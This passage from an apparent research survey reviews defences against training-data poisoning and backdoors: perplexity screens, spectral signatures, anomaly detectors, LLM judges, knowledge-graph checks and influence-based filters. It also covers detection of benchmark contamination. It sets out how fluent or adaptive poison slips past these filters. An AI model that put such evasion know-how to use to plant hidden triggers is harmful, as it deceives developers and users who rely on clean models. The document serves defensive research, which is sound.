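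The screen should work well on poison that contains hundreds of random tokens, as in the gibberish experiments, but it does badly on fluent poison. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, planted poison in three kinds of benchmark data and scored each input with GPT-2, an early language model. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of the clean inputs.

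| Data | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| Tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| Open-ended questions | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

The screen did worse than chance, since flagging 5% of the inputs at random would have caught about 5% of the poison. The poisoned inputs looked more probable than the clean ones. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning, which overlapped so much with clean examples that a threshold catching 15% of the poison also removed 18% of the clean examples.

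An auditor could reverse the screen and flag text that looks too probable, but two studies of documents retrieved by a model suggest that this would be unreliable. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), such a screen caught all of the machine-written false news at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 31% after a small change to how the articles were produced. Careful, conventional prose is also easy to predict, and *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) warns that a reversed threshold would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages.

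Developers' quality filters can make the problem worse because they favor polished text. Zhang and colleagues ran a widely used quality classifier on text from Poison Fountain, the service that generates subtly false material. The classifier rated 42.6% of it good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from the raw crawl. Filtering with this classifier alone would therefore make Poison Fountain's text almost four times as common relative to ordinary pages.

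### Unusual representations

Screens that look inside a model began with image classifiers. A classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, before it chooses a label. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced a way to search these lists for poison:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Take all the pictures with one label and subtract their average representation from each.
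3. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Score each picture by its squared distance from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores and train again.

The method works when the classifier treats the trigger as strong evidence for the label, because pictures with the trigger then lie far from the average in the same direction. In the original tests, it often removed every poisoned picture. After retraining, the classifier's error rate on pictures with the trigger was within 1% of the rate for a classifier trained on clean data.

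A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported tests in which the method mostly failed. Each suspect category had 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The experimenters gave the screen the category to search and let it flag 135 pictures. It found none of the poisoned pictures in most of the tests and almost half of them in the best one. The poisoned pictures did not lie far from the others.

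Researchers still adapt the idea, for example to models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). Pretraining text is harder to screen this way because it has no labels, so an auditor would need another way to decide which documents to compare.

Newer anomaly detectors work without labels. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three of them on a mixture of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. CVDD learns a description of normal text and flags whatever fits it poorly. DATE trains a model on simple word and sequence tasks, and SIK looks for texts that lie apart from the rest. Each detector examined the instructions alone, the responses alone, and the two together, and flagged 2% of the texts. That is about the true share of poison, but a real auditor would not know that share.

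| Detector | Poison caught, instructions | Poison caught, responses | Poison caught, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Five of the nine combinations caught none of the planted poison. DATE had the highest detection rate, 40%, but that figure is misleading because 98% of its flags were wrong. Furukawa and Oprea had removed duplicate texts before the test, and the published rates imply that only about five distinct poisoned instructions remained, of which DATE found two.

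CVDD's flags on responses could help an auditor discover an attack, although deleting every flagged response would still leave about 60% of the poison in place. About 37% of the flags were right, so an auditor who read seven of them would have a 96% chance of reading at least one poisoned response, compared with about 13% for seven examples drawn at random from the whole dataset. One poisoned response could be enough to reveal the attack, if the auditor recognised it. But the auditor would have had no basis beforehand for choosing CVDD over the other two, or for running it on the responses rather than the instructions.

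### A language model as judge

A language model can also act as a judge, screening each document against criteria the auditor writes. The model returns a verdict or a score, and the auditor removes rejected documents from the training data. Unlike a perplexity screen, a judge can respond to what a text means.

Furukawa and Oprea asked a judge to assess the same examples for relevance to the task, responsiveness, safety, privacy and respect for safeguards. The judge flagged 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. These figures imply that it also flagged nearly 5% of the clean examples, so it did no better than chance. The poisoned examples were competent and on topic, so a judge that reads one example at a time has little reason to flag them. *Thought-Transfer* also tried a language model as a rater and found that it could not usefully separate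 poisoned reasoning from clean reasoning.

Better instructions might help against some attacks, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some poison survived filtering even when the defenders were fully informed about the attack.

The judge needs checking too. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which poisoning 1% of a judge's training data greatly inflated an attacker's scores. If a developer trains the judge on the same kind of web text it will screen, one attack could affect both the judge and the text.

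### Checking statements against known facts

A subtly false medical article can be fluent, relevant and polite, and so pass all the screens above. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a public training corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful errors but scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks.

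To catch such errors, the team compared statements with a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 medical facts. Each fact links two concepts by a relation, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. A language model first breaks a passage into statements of this form. Software then finds the closest concepts and relation in the database, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the database does not contain the resulting combination, the software counts the statement as false. It reverses this result if the statement contains a "not".

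The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, far more than the judge or the anomaly detectors caught in their tests. It screened model-written text rather than a training corpus, but an auditor could run it on medical documents in the same way. False alarms would be a serious obstacle. In the study, 80.3% of flags were right, and the check classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, if only 1% of the medical passages in a corpus were harmful, roughly one flag in 60 would be right.

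Many of the false alarms may come from gaps in the database. The software cannot distinguish a true statement that nobody has entered from a false one, so it would wrongly flag statements about recent discoveries and rare diseases most often. The check also cannot detect a backdoor that contains no medical claims.

### Influence on the trained model

The screens so far examine what a document looks like or states. An influence screen instead estimates what the document does to the model. The direct way to find out would be to train the model twice, with and without the document, and compare the results. *Influence functions* estimate the difference without retraining, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, by calculating what would happen if training gave the document slightly more weight. The usual formula is

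influence of document *i* on *f* ≈ −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*ᵢ.

Here *f* is a measure of the model's behaviour, such as the probability it gives to a particular answer, and *L*ᵢ is its error on document *i*. The symbol ∇ means a gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. The minus sign is there because training changes the parameters to reduce the error. *H* describes how the total error curves around the trained model, which corrects for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. A document has a large positive influence if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that increases *f*.

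*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies this to models that summarise documents. The defenders fine-tune a model on the suspect data, then estimate each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents. They rank the examples by influence and check the top ones for mismatches in meaning, such as a positive document with a negative summary. For models with 400 million parameters, the estimates took less than an hour on one graphics card.

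Choosing *f* is difficult when the backdoor is unknown. Here the poison changed how the model summarised ordinary documents, so clean documents were a sensible test. A backdoor changes little until its trigger appears, so its average influence on clean documents may be close to zero. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that traces a bad answer to the training examples behind it, and even to particular words in them, but someone must see the bad answer first.

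*GradSentry* (2026) examines each example's own gradient, so it doesn't require choosing an *f*. In its tests, the gradients of poisoned examples were spread more evenly over many directions than those of clean examples, and this difference was enough to remove backdoor data in fine-tuning. The method must compute a gradient for every example, and nobody has shown that it works in pretraining.

Wu and colleagues tested a simpler sign of what a model has learned. They fine-tuned a model on the poisoned data and measured how badly it predicted each answer. They expected the poisoned answers to be the hardest to predict, but those were the easiest. For tweets and open-ended questions, practically every poisoned example had a lower error than practically every clean one. Reversing the ranking would have separated the two almost perfectly in this test, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge.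 On a real corpus, the reversed ranking would probably also flag boilerplate and anything else a model learns quickly.

### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that these failures have a common cause. Most defences treat poison as an outlier. This works in classical statistics because the statistician knows roughly how sound data should be distributed, for instance in a bell curve. Nobody has such a description of all natural images, or, surely, of web text.

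Without a description of sound data, a trigger can't be distinguished from any other feature that a model associates with an answer. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet photographs and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. An auditor who looked through the cat photographs would have found that some of the cats wore hats, but that all of these were correctly labelled.

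An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet answer "tennis ball", whatever else the picture contains. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) similarly found small patches that worked as triggers in models trained only on clean data. If a planted trigger, such as a hat, affects a model in the same way as a natural one, such as a tennis ball, no general test can tell them apart.

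Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about natural data or about attacks. Spectral signatures assume that the model's internal representations of poisoned examples differ measurably from those of clean ones. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not improve the model's performance on clean inputs. Some assume that every useful natural feature occurs in more examples than an attacker could plant, which is unrealistic because models learn many useful features from only a few examples. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence makes can try to violate it.

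The argument rules out a universal detector. It leaves open whether some assumption holds for every attack worth worrying about, and Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that an attacker cannot easily violate: the backdoor is the *strongest* feature in the data. To define strength, let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with a feature, after training on exactly *k* other examples with that feature. Here a higher output means more confidence in the label that the training data gives. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more example,

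*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

With no poisoned examples, the model should not respond to the trigger as the attacker wants, so *g*(0) is low. If the attack succeeds, *g* is high once all the poisoned examples are included. The output must therefore rise somewhere in between, and steeply if a few examples are enough to raise it. If a natural feature is stronger still, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's, and the auditor should want to know about it first.

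Measuring strength directly takes a great deal of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, in eight ways, and for each one trained 100,000 small models on random parts of the data. They estimated each picture's effect on every prediction by comparing models that had trained on it with models that had not, then searched for groups of pictures that strongly reinforced one another. They removed the 10% of pictures with the highest scores (20% in one case) and trained again. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85% across the eight cases, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by two or three percentage points.

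Spectral signatures did about as well in some of these cases but left accuracy at 31% or below in three. Another method, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean inputs, matched the new method in almost every case. The experiment is therefore good evidence that strong features can reveal these backdoors, but it gives little reason to prefer the assumption that backdoors are strong features over other assumptions.

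One of the eight cases had so many poisoned pictures that a random half of the data already contained enough to teach the backdoor, and adding more made no measurable difference. The backdoor's strength therefore appeared to be zero until the team trained models on smaller parts of the data. A single document may likewise have almost no influence on a language model if hundreds of others teach the same behaviour.

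### Searching for shared influence

*TraceGuard*, the filter for pairs of images and text, takes up the idea that a small set of poison must have a strong *collective* influence. It does not train the model or calculate gradients. Instead it looks for relationships that examples with a common purpose are likely to leave in the data:

1. Public models convert every image and every text into a list of numbers.
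2. The filter finds each image's nearest neighbours and checks whether their texts also resemble one another, then does the same starting from the text.
3. It looks for phrases that recur across the data, and for phrases whose removal makes a text fit its image's neighbours better.
4. It ranks the examples on several combinations of these measures and selects those near the top of more than one ranking.
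5. It looks for patterns that the selected examples share, adjusts the selection to match, and decides how much to remove.

Across 19 planted attacks, the filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and removed 5.4% of the clean examples. The best of the three other filters caught 46.9% of the poison and removed 23.0% of the clean examples. Training on the filtered data left the attack's success rate at or below 1% in 13 of the 19 cases.

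These are the best results of any screen described here, but they do not carry over directly to a text corpus. Several of the measures compare an image with its text, and the text of a web page has no paired counterpart to compare it with. In a test that varied the share of poison for one attack, the filter missed the poison at all four shares below 5%. By comparison, 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion are a share of 0.000025%. In another case the filter caught 91% of the poison, but the remaining examples were enough for the attack to work as well as before.

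The most informative tests of the influence argument involved attackers who knew exactly how the filter worked. In one test, they reduced the share of poison caught to 1%, but their success rate without any filter also fell, from 87% to 8%. This fits the argument, since hiding the poison removed most of its effect. In another, they reduced the share caught to 13%, and their success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Effective poison must influence the model, but not necessarily in a way that a particular filter measures.

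Strong influence does not prove an attack. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding a picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed. Similarly, the only pages about an obscure village or a small language may have an unusually large effect on what a language model learns about it. That may partly explain why *TraceGuard* removed up to a fifth of data that contained no poison. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% means a million false alarms per billion documents, so an auditor of a web corpus would need another way to tell rare knowledge from poison.

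### Why a fabricating centre is easier to find

The statistical tests that exposed centre 2013 also looked for data that did not belong with the rest. They succeeded where many poison screens fail, partly because the centre supplied 438 patients. Suppose invented readings differ from real ones by a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference would be unnoticeable in one patient, but averaged over 438 it is about four times the standard error, before any allowance for normal differences between centres. A poisoned document is a single observation, and if an attacker posts 250 of them on 250 websites, the auditor has no group to average.

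The centre's number on every record also helped the statisticians, because they knew which patients to group before they knew that anything was wrong. A screen for poison has to find the group and the fault at the same time, unless the poisoned documents share a site, an author or a phrase.

The fabricator also had to make many variables look natural at once, on the same form that every other centre used. Someone writing a poisoned document chooses its subject, length and style, and can use a language model to make the prose look natural.

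Finally, a clinical trial largely meets the condition that Khaddaj and colleagues consider essential. All its patients satisfy the same entry rules and undergo the same measurements, so data from the other centres show what sound data should look like.

An auditor can recover some of these advantages when the training data comes from identifiable contributors. Furukawa and Oprea's detectors scored each example separately, although one contributor could have supplied all 100 poisoned examples. Adding up each contributor's scores, as the trial software adds up tests for each centre, might reveal a pattern too weak to detect in any single example. This is an inference from the trials, and a developer could test it by planting poison under a few accounts and comparing the two ways of scoring. Adding up scores would probably fail against an attacker who opened a hundred accounts and sent one example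 from each.

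## Benchmark contamination: when a clean audit result means something

Benchmark contamination is easier to search for than poison because the auditor knows what to look for, namely the test questions. Even so, a leading benchmark can stay in use long after models have seen its answers. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems widely used to compare models, which it had published 18 months earlier.

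### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or request that a programmer has already resolved, and the model has to change the project's code so that a set of hidden tests passes. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as the Verified set.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark: faulty tests and contamination. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Others checked for features that the description left out. These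 problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Expert review had not prevented these faults, just as it had not prevented wrong answers in other benchmarks' keys.

The faulty tests also helped expose the contamination, because a model could pass some of them only by using information that was not in the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the description did not explicitly call for and the approximate software version that introduced it.

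OpenAI then had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the solutions, so another model checked whether it had given too much away in the most striking cases. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so after receiving only a problem's identifier.

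These examples show that each model had seen some of the problems. OpenAI did not publish how many, or how many points this added to the models' scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both in four other models. Human experts described each problem to a model piece by piece, without showing it any of the code, and checked whether the model gave correct details that the experts had not yet revealed. Every model gave such details for more than 65% of the problems, and parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18%.

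A model can give a correct detail without having memorized it, just as anyone who knows a project well can guess which file contains a bug. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, but up to 53% for material outside it. The 65% figure would be more informative with a similar comparison.

In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects by renaming files and functions (a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordering the code, rewriting parts of it without changing what it did, and rewording the descriptions. The models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise left scores unchanged on problems that had appeared only after the models' release, so it does not seem to make problems harder in general. The drop suggests that the models had relied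 on familiar names and layouts. However, it may reflect familiarity with the projects rather than with the solutions, and familiarity with a popular project is also useful in real programming work.

Some developers still use the benchmark. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation before releasing Claude Opus 4.7 and left the flagged ones out of its headline scores. This corrects the scores only if the screen finds most of the memorised problems. *SWE Atlas*, itself a programming benchmark, compared models' successful solutions with the original fixes and found little similarity. That makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model could remember what was wrong and write the fix differently.

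### Searching the corpus

A developer can look for test questions directly in its training data. The usual method searches for shared runs of words, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a recent version:

1. Split each test item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage.
2. Build an index of the runs of eight tokens in these texts.
3. Look for any of these runs in every training document, and extend each match token by token.
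4. Score the overlap, giving more weight to rare runs and requiring a closer match for short items.
5. Remove the documents that match.

The weighting matters because an eight-word match on "which of the following is the most likely" could come from many exams, whereas an eight-word match containing an unusual name probably comes from one question.

The highest match rate in the K2-Horizon data was 0.026% of documents, in a fine-tuning set. Even a rate this low could cover a whole test, because it is a share of the documents, not of the test questions. In a set of 10 million documents, it would amount to 2,600 documents, enough to include every question of a 500-question test five times.

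Test questions appear in web text for several reasons. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching very large corpora, found cases where the benchmark's designers had taken questions from the web, where online quizzes had copied them from the benchmark, and where papers or blogs had quoted them as examples. Some matching documents contained the question without the answer, and others only superficially resembled a test question.

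If the search covers all the data, a clean result is strong evidence that the corpus contains no exact copies. But a search can easily miss some of the data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appear word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Ai2 had run the standard search on its data and reported the model's ZebraLogic score. It has since corrected the error.

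A clean result is much weaker evidence that the training data contains no reworded copies. The questions "A baker sells 12 loaves an hour for 5 hours. How many loaves is that?" and "If a shop gets through a dozen loaves every hour, what is its total after five?" have the same answer but share no three consecutive words. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search will not find paraphrased or translated items. A search that also accepts similar words finds a few more. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 test items from seven benchmarks that only this kind of search flagged.

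Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning instead. They converted all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data into lists of numbers that represent meaning, picked out the texts closest to each test item, and had a language model judge whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. They then tried several developers' word-matching methods on the equivalents. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them, and the methods combined removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

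The team calls its figures lower limits because it did not check every document, but false positives could make them too high. In a test against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs the judge had accepted. If the recheck left a false-positive rate of 1%, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would still have a 63% chance of at least one false match. The definition is also broad. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of code will contain.

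Training on such equivalents can still raise scores. The team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on those questions and on the other half, which was held out of training. When equivalents made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the team estimated for real data, accuracy on the held-out half still rose by 10 to 11 points. The search had found no equivalents of MuSR questions in Olmo 3's own data, so the experiment shows that this rate can raise scores, but not that it raised Olmo 3's published score.

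### Testing a model for familiarity

An auditor without access to the corpus has to look for signs of contamination in the model. Language models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on, but they also give high probabilities to predictable text they haven't seen. For a single passage, the increase from training is often too small to reveal contamination. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) found that scores based on these probabilities separated seen from unseen text hardly better than chance in much of the Pile, a public training corpus.

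Newer methods therefore pool the evidence from many passages. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them:

- *LLM Dataset Inference* needs a second set of texts that the model has certainly not seen. It computes several measures of familiarity for every text, uses half of the data to learn how to combine them, and uses the rest to test whether the benchmark is more familiar on average than the unseen set.
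- *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* makes its own unseen set. A small model trained on part of the benchmark writes new endings for the remaining texts. The method then tests whether familiarity helps to tell real endings from artificial ones, beyond what the wording already reveals.
- *CoDeC* puts another item from the same benchmark in front of each item. This usually makes an unfamiliar text easier to predict, but it helps less if the model already knows the material. The contamination score is the share of items that become harder to predict. A score above 80% counts as contaminated, one below 60% as clean, and anything between as inconclusive.

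The study covered 25 models, most of them fine-tuned and none larger than 27 billion parameters. It scored the methods on data whose use in training could be established. Of 335 outcomes, 201 (60%) were correct. The table breaks them down by method, with inconclusive results counted as failures.

| Method | Parts of the Pile | OLMo 2 | Medical models | Polish models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
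| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 18 of 28 | 47 of 66 | 105 of 144 (73%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not tested | not tested | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 28 | 35 of 66 | 71 of 144 (49%) |

Some of these totals make the methods look better than they are. On the Pile, CoDeC reported contamination in all 32 cases, half of which were clean. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 13 of 15 cases on OLMo 2, but only three of those cases involved data from training, so reporting "clean" every time would have been right in 12.

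LLM Dataset Inference worked best when its comparison texts came from the same source as the suspect texts. On OLMo 2, it wrongly reported training on two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, for every model size. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that these false positives came from differences in difficulty or style between the benchmarks' training and test questions. Similarly, the centre with the highest inconsistency score in the stroke trial stood out because its patients were older and sicker.

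Its clean results were no more dependable. For the medical models, it raised no false alarms but detected only 4 of the 14 cases in which a model had trained on the data, so 10 of its 24 clean results were wrong.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed mainly because it had too little text. The small model, trained on only 2,000 documents, wrote endings that were easy to recognise as artificial, which hid any sign of familiarity. With endings from a model trained on nearly all the available text, correct results on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Few benchmarks have enough text to train such a model.

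Rewording weakens many of these signals too. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math, which they considered contaminated, the first 40% of each question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In 16 attempts per question, it reached the right answer at least once for 40% of the original questions but only 18% of reworded ones. A test based on completing questions would therefore produce much less evidence of contamination if a developer had trained on a paraphrased copy.

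One proposed test for contamination relies on the answers to benchmark questions instead of their wording. The auditor makes the model give its final answer immediately, with no written reasoning, first to the original questions and then to versions with different numbers. A model that can do the arithmetic without written steps should score about equally well on both. A model that has learned to link each question to its answer will do worse on the new versions, where the memorized answer is wrong. The new numbers have to be as easy to work with as the old ones, or a drop in score caused by harder arithmetic will look like contamination. The published procedure for writing new versions works only for numerical problems.

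Later training can also hide contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that continued reinforcement learning hid more of the evidence.

Some recent audits report their uncertainty. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) gives a 95% interval for each contamination score. One score for IFEval, a test of instruction following, is 0.33 with an interval from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. The study does not interpret its scores for Claude models, because they mostly reflected how the models responded to different prompts.

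### How many test items an audit needs

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) calculates the power of a familiarity test, its chance of detecting contamination when it exists, from two quantities. These are α, the share of benchmark items the model has seen, and *e*, the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. If the scores follow a bell curve and *e* is 0.5, about 31% of unseen items look more familiar than the average seen item.

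If a share α of the items is contaminated, the benchmark's average score rises by α*e* standard deviations. The average of *m* items has a standard error of 1/√*m* standard deviations, so the rise amounts to α*e*√*m* standard errors. A test at 5% significance raises the alarm at about 1.64 standard errors. To pass that point 80% of the time, the expected rise has to be about 0.84 higher, or 2.486 in total by the paper's figures. Setting α*e*√*m* equal to 2.486 and solving for *m* gives

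*m* ≈ (2.486 ÷ (α*e*))².

With α = 0.1 and *e* = 0.5, the auditor needs about 2,500 items. Halving the contaminated share quadruples that number. The next table uses the same formula to give the smallest contaminated share that an audit would detect 80% of the time.

| Separation (*e*) | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
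| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

"None" means that the audit would have less than an 80% chance of detecting contamination even if the model had seen every item. If *e* were 0.5 and a model had seen 100 (20%) of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the audit would still come back clean more than a fifth of the time.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are correct only if the auditor knows exactly how unseen items score. In practice, the auditor estimates this from items known to be clean, which adds sampling error. An audit with 500 benchmark items and 500 clean ones has only the power that the formula gives for 250 items, so the smallest detectable share at *e* = 0.5 rises from 22% to 31%. With only 250 clean items, no benchmark, however large, would bring that share below 31%.

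The value of *e* depends on what the model saw. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on 200 reading-comprehension questions, with four copies of each. Exact copies raised the separation by 1.01 compared with matching runs without the questions, and copies with shuffled words raised it by 0.44. Paraphrases, of which they had only 138, raised it by 0.70, so a familiarity test can detect some contamination that a word search would miss. Training on the answers alone had no measurable effect. A question that appears once among trillions of tokens would probably leave a much fainter trace than the exact copies did here.

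### Where the formula failed

Shihab and colleagues then tested the formula. They continued training small models on a random half of a set of news or encyclopaedia articles, so that they knew which articles each model had been trained on, and built mock benchmarks in which 20% of the articles came from that half. Nine of the 12 combinations of model and text passed their validity checks. For these, the formula prescribed 14 to 72 items to reach a power of 80%, but the actual power was between 1% and 74%. In the eight cases where the team could estimate how many items were needed, the formula had prescribed 54% to 86% of that number.

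The formula's derivation assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for a few dozen items. The team's significance test was also conservative at this sample size, and the study did not separate the two causes. The approximation should improve with more items. In an earlier experiment where the formula prescribed 208 to 371 items, the audits reached 80% power with at most 256 to 512. An auditor can still use the formula to estimate a rough minimum.

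Instead of using the formula, Shihab and colleagues simulate the audit before running it. They take scores from items known to be seen or unseen, draw many mock benchmarks with the chosen share of contaminated items, and run the real significance test on each. They find the smallest size that reliably reaches 80% power, then check it on held-out scores and increase it up to twofold if necessary. In eight of the nine cases, the resulting sizes gave 79% to 92% power and were one to two times as large as necessary. In the ninth, the simulation never reached 80%, so the procedure produced no recommended size. The formula had given 22 items for that case, which yielded 1% power.

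Their most useful validity check needs no access to the model. It tests whether a classifier given only the text can tell the suspect items from the clean ones. If it can, a difference in the model's familiarity with the two groups may just reflect a difference in content. Six of the team's early comparisons failed this check because the two groups came from different collections. The check might also have shown that the test questions of MMLU and DROP were unsuitable as a clean comparison.

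The simulation tests used only small models, with at most 410 million parameters, trained on each article four times. The procedure also requires items known to be in the model's training data, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model. An auditor without such items cannot estimate *e*, but can still publish the detectable share for several possible values of *e*, as in the table above. Readers could then at least see how much contamination a clean result could have missed.

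### Identifying individual documents

A positive result for a whole benchmark does not show which of its questions were in the model's training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (November 2026) describes how to list individual documents used in training while limiting the share that are listed wrongly.

The auditor splits each document into passages, scores every passage for familiarity, and combines the scores so that a few very familiar passages stand out. The auditor then compares the suspect document's score with those of *n* documents known to be unseen. If *b* of them score at least as high, the p-value is (1 + *b*) ÷ (1 + *n*).

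The auditor then ranks the *m* suspect documents by p-value, smallest first, finds the largest rank *r* at which the p-value is no more than *rq* ÷ *m*, and lists the first *r* documents. This rule, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, keeps the expected share of wrong entries in the list at or below *q* if the unseen documents are comparable with the suspect ones.

The number of unseen documents limits how short a non-empty list can be. With 99 unseen documents, no p-value can be smaller than 0.01. For 100 suspects and a *q* of 10%, the condition then requires a rank of at least ten, so the auditor can list either no documents or at least ten. With 999 unseen documents, the list could contain a single suspect.

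The framework also includes a test of the whole collection. The study applied both tests to collections of 30, 50 and 100 documents. The table shows the results for collections where the model had trained on half of the documents.

| Type of data | Collections detected | Training documents listed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, pretraining | 75% to 100% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic educational text, fine-tuning | 97% to 100% | Under 33% |
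| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning | 100% | About 75% |

The columns differ because weak evidence adds up across a group, as it did for the fabricating centre. The study suggests that fine-tuning leaves clearer traces because models are trained on the same documents repeatedly. Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because the model was trained on the medical records only twice and on the synthetic text ten times.

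In all three cases, less than 10% of the listed documents were false positives on average, as intended. When the team changed the unseen medical records to include too many long answers, the rate rose above 10% in collections with few training documents.

Removing the questions on such a list from a benchmark and scoring the model again would hardly change an inflated score if the list contained only a tenth of the questions the model had seen, the same share as for the scientific papers. The method suits a copyright owner better, since a short list of well-supported examples may be enough for a complaint.

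### What new questions can settle

A developer who wants to know how well a model performs can avoid most of these difficulties by testing it on questions it cannot have seen. OpenAI recommends privately written tests and, until more of them exist, SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning found fewer and milder signs of contamination. A private test measures current ability without anyone having to know what was in the corpus, but it does not show whether an earlier score on a public test was inflated.

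An auditor can estimate how much contamination has inflated a model's score by comparing its results on old and new questions of equal difficulty. Suppose the model has a true success rate of 80%, and the auditor has 500 questions of each kind. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Multiplying this by 2.486 gives the inflation that a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, which is about 6 points. Most users of a benchmark care about this inflation rather than the share of questions the model has seen.

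Equal difficulty is hard to guarantee when different people write the questions in different years. Disguising the old questions, as Chen and colleagues did, or changing the numbers in them, as Lan and colleagues did, keeps the difficulty closer to the original.

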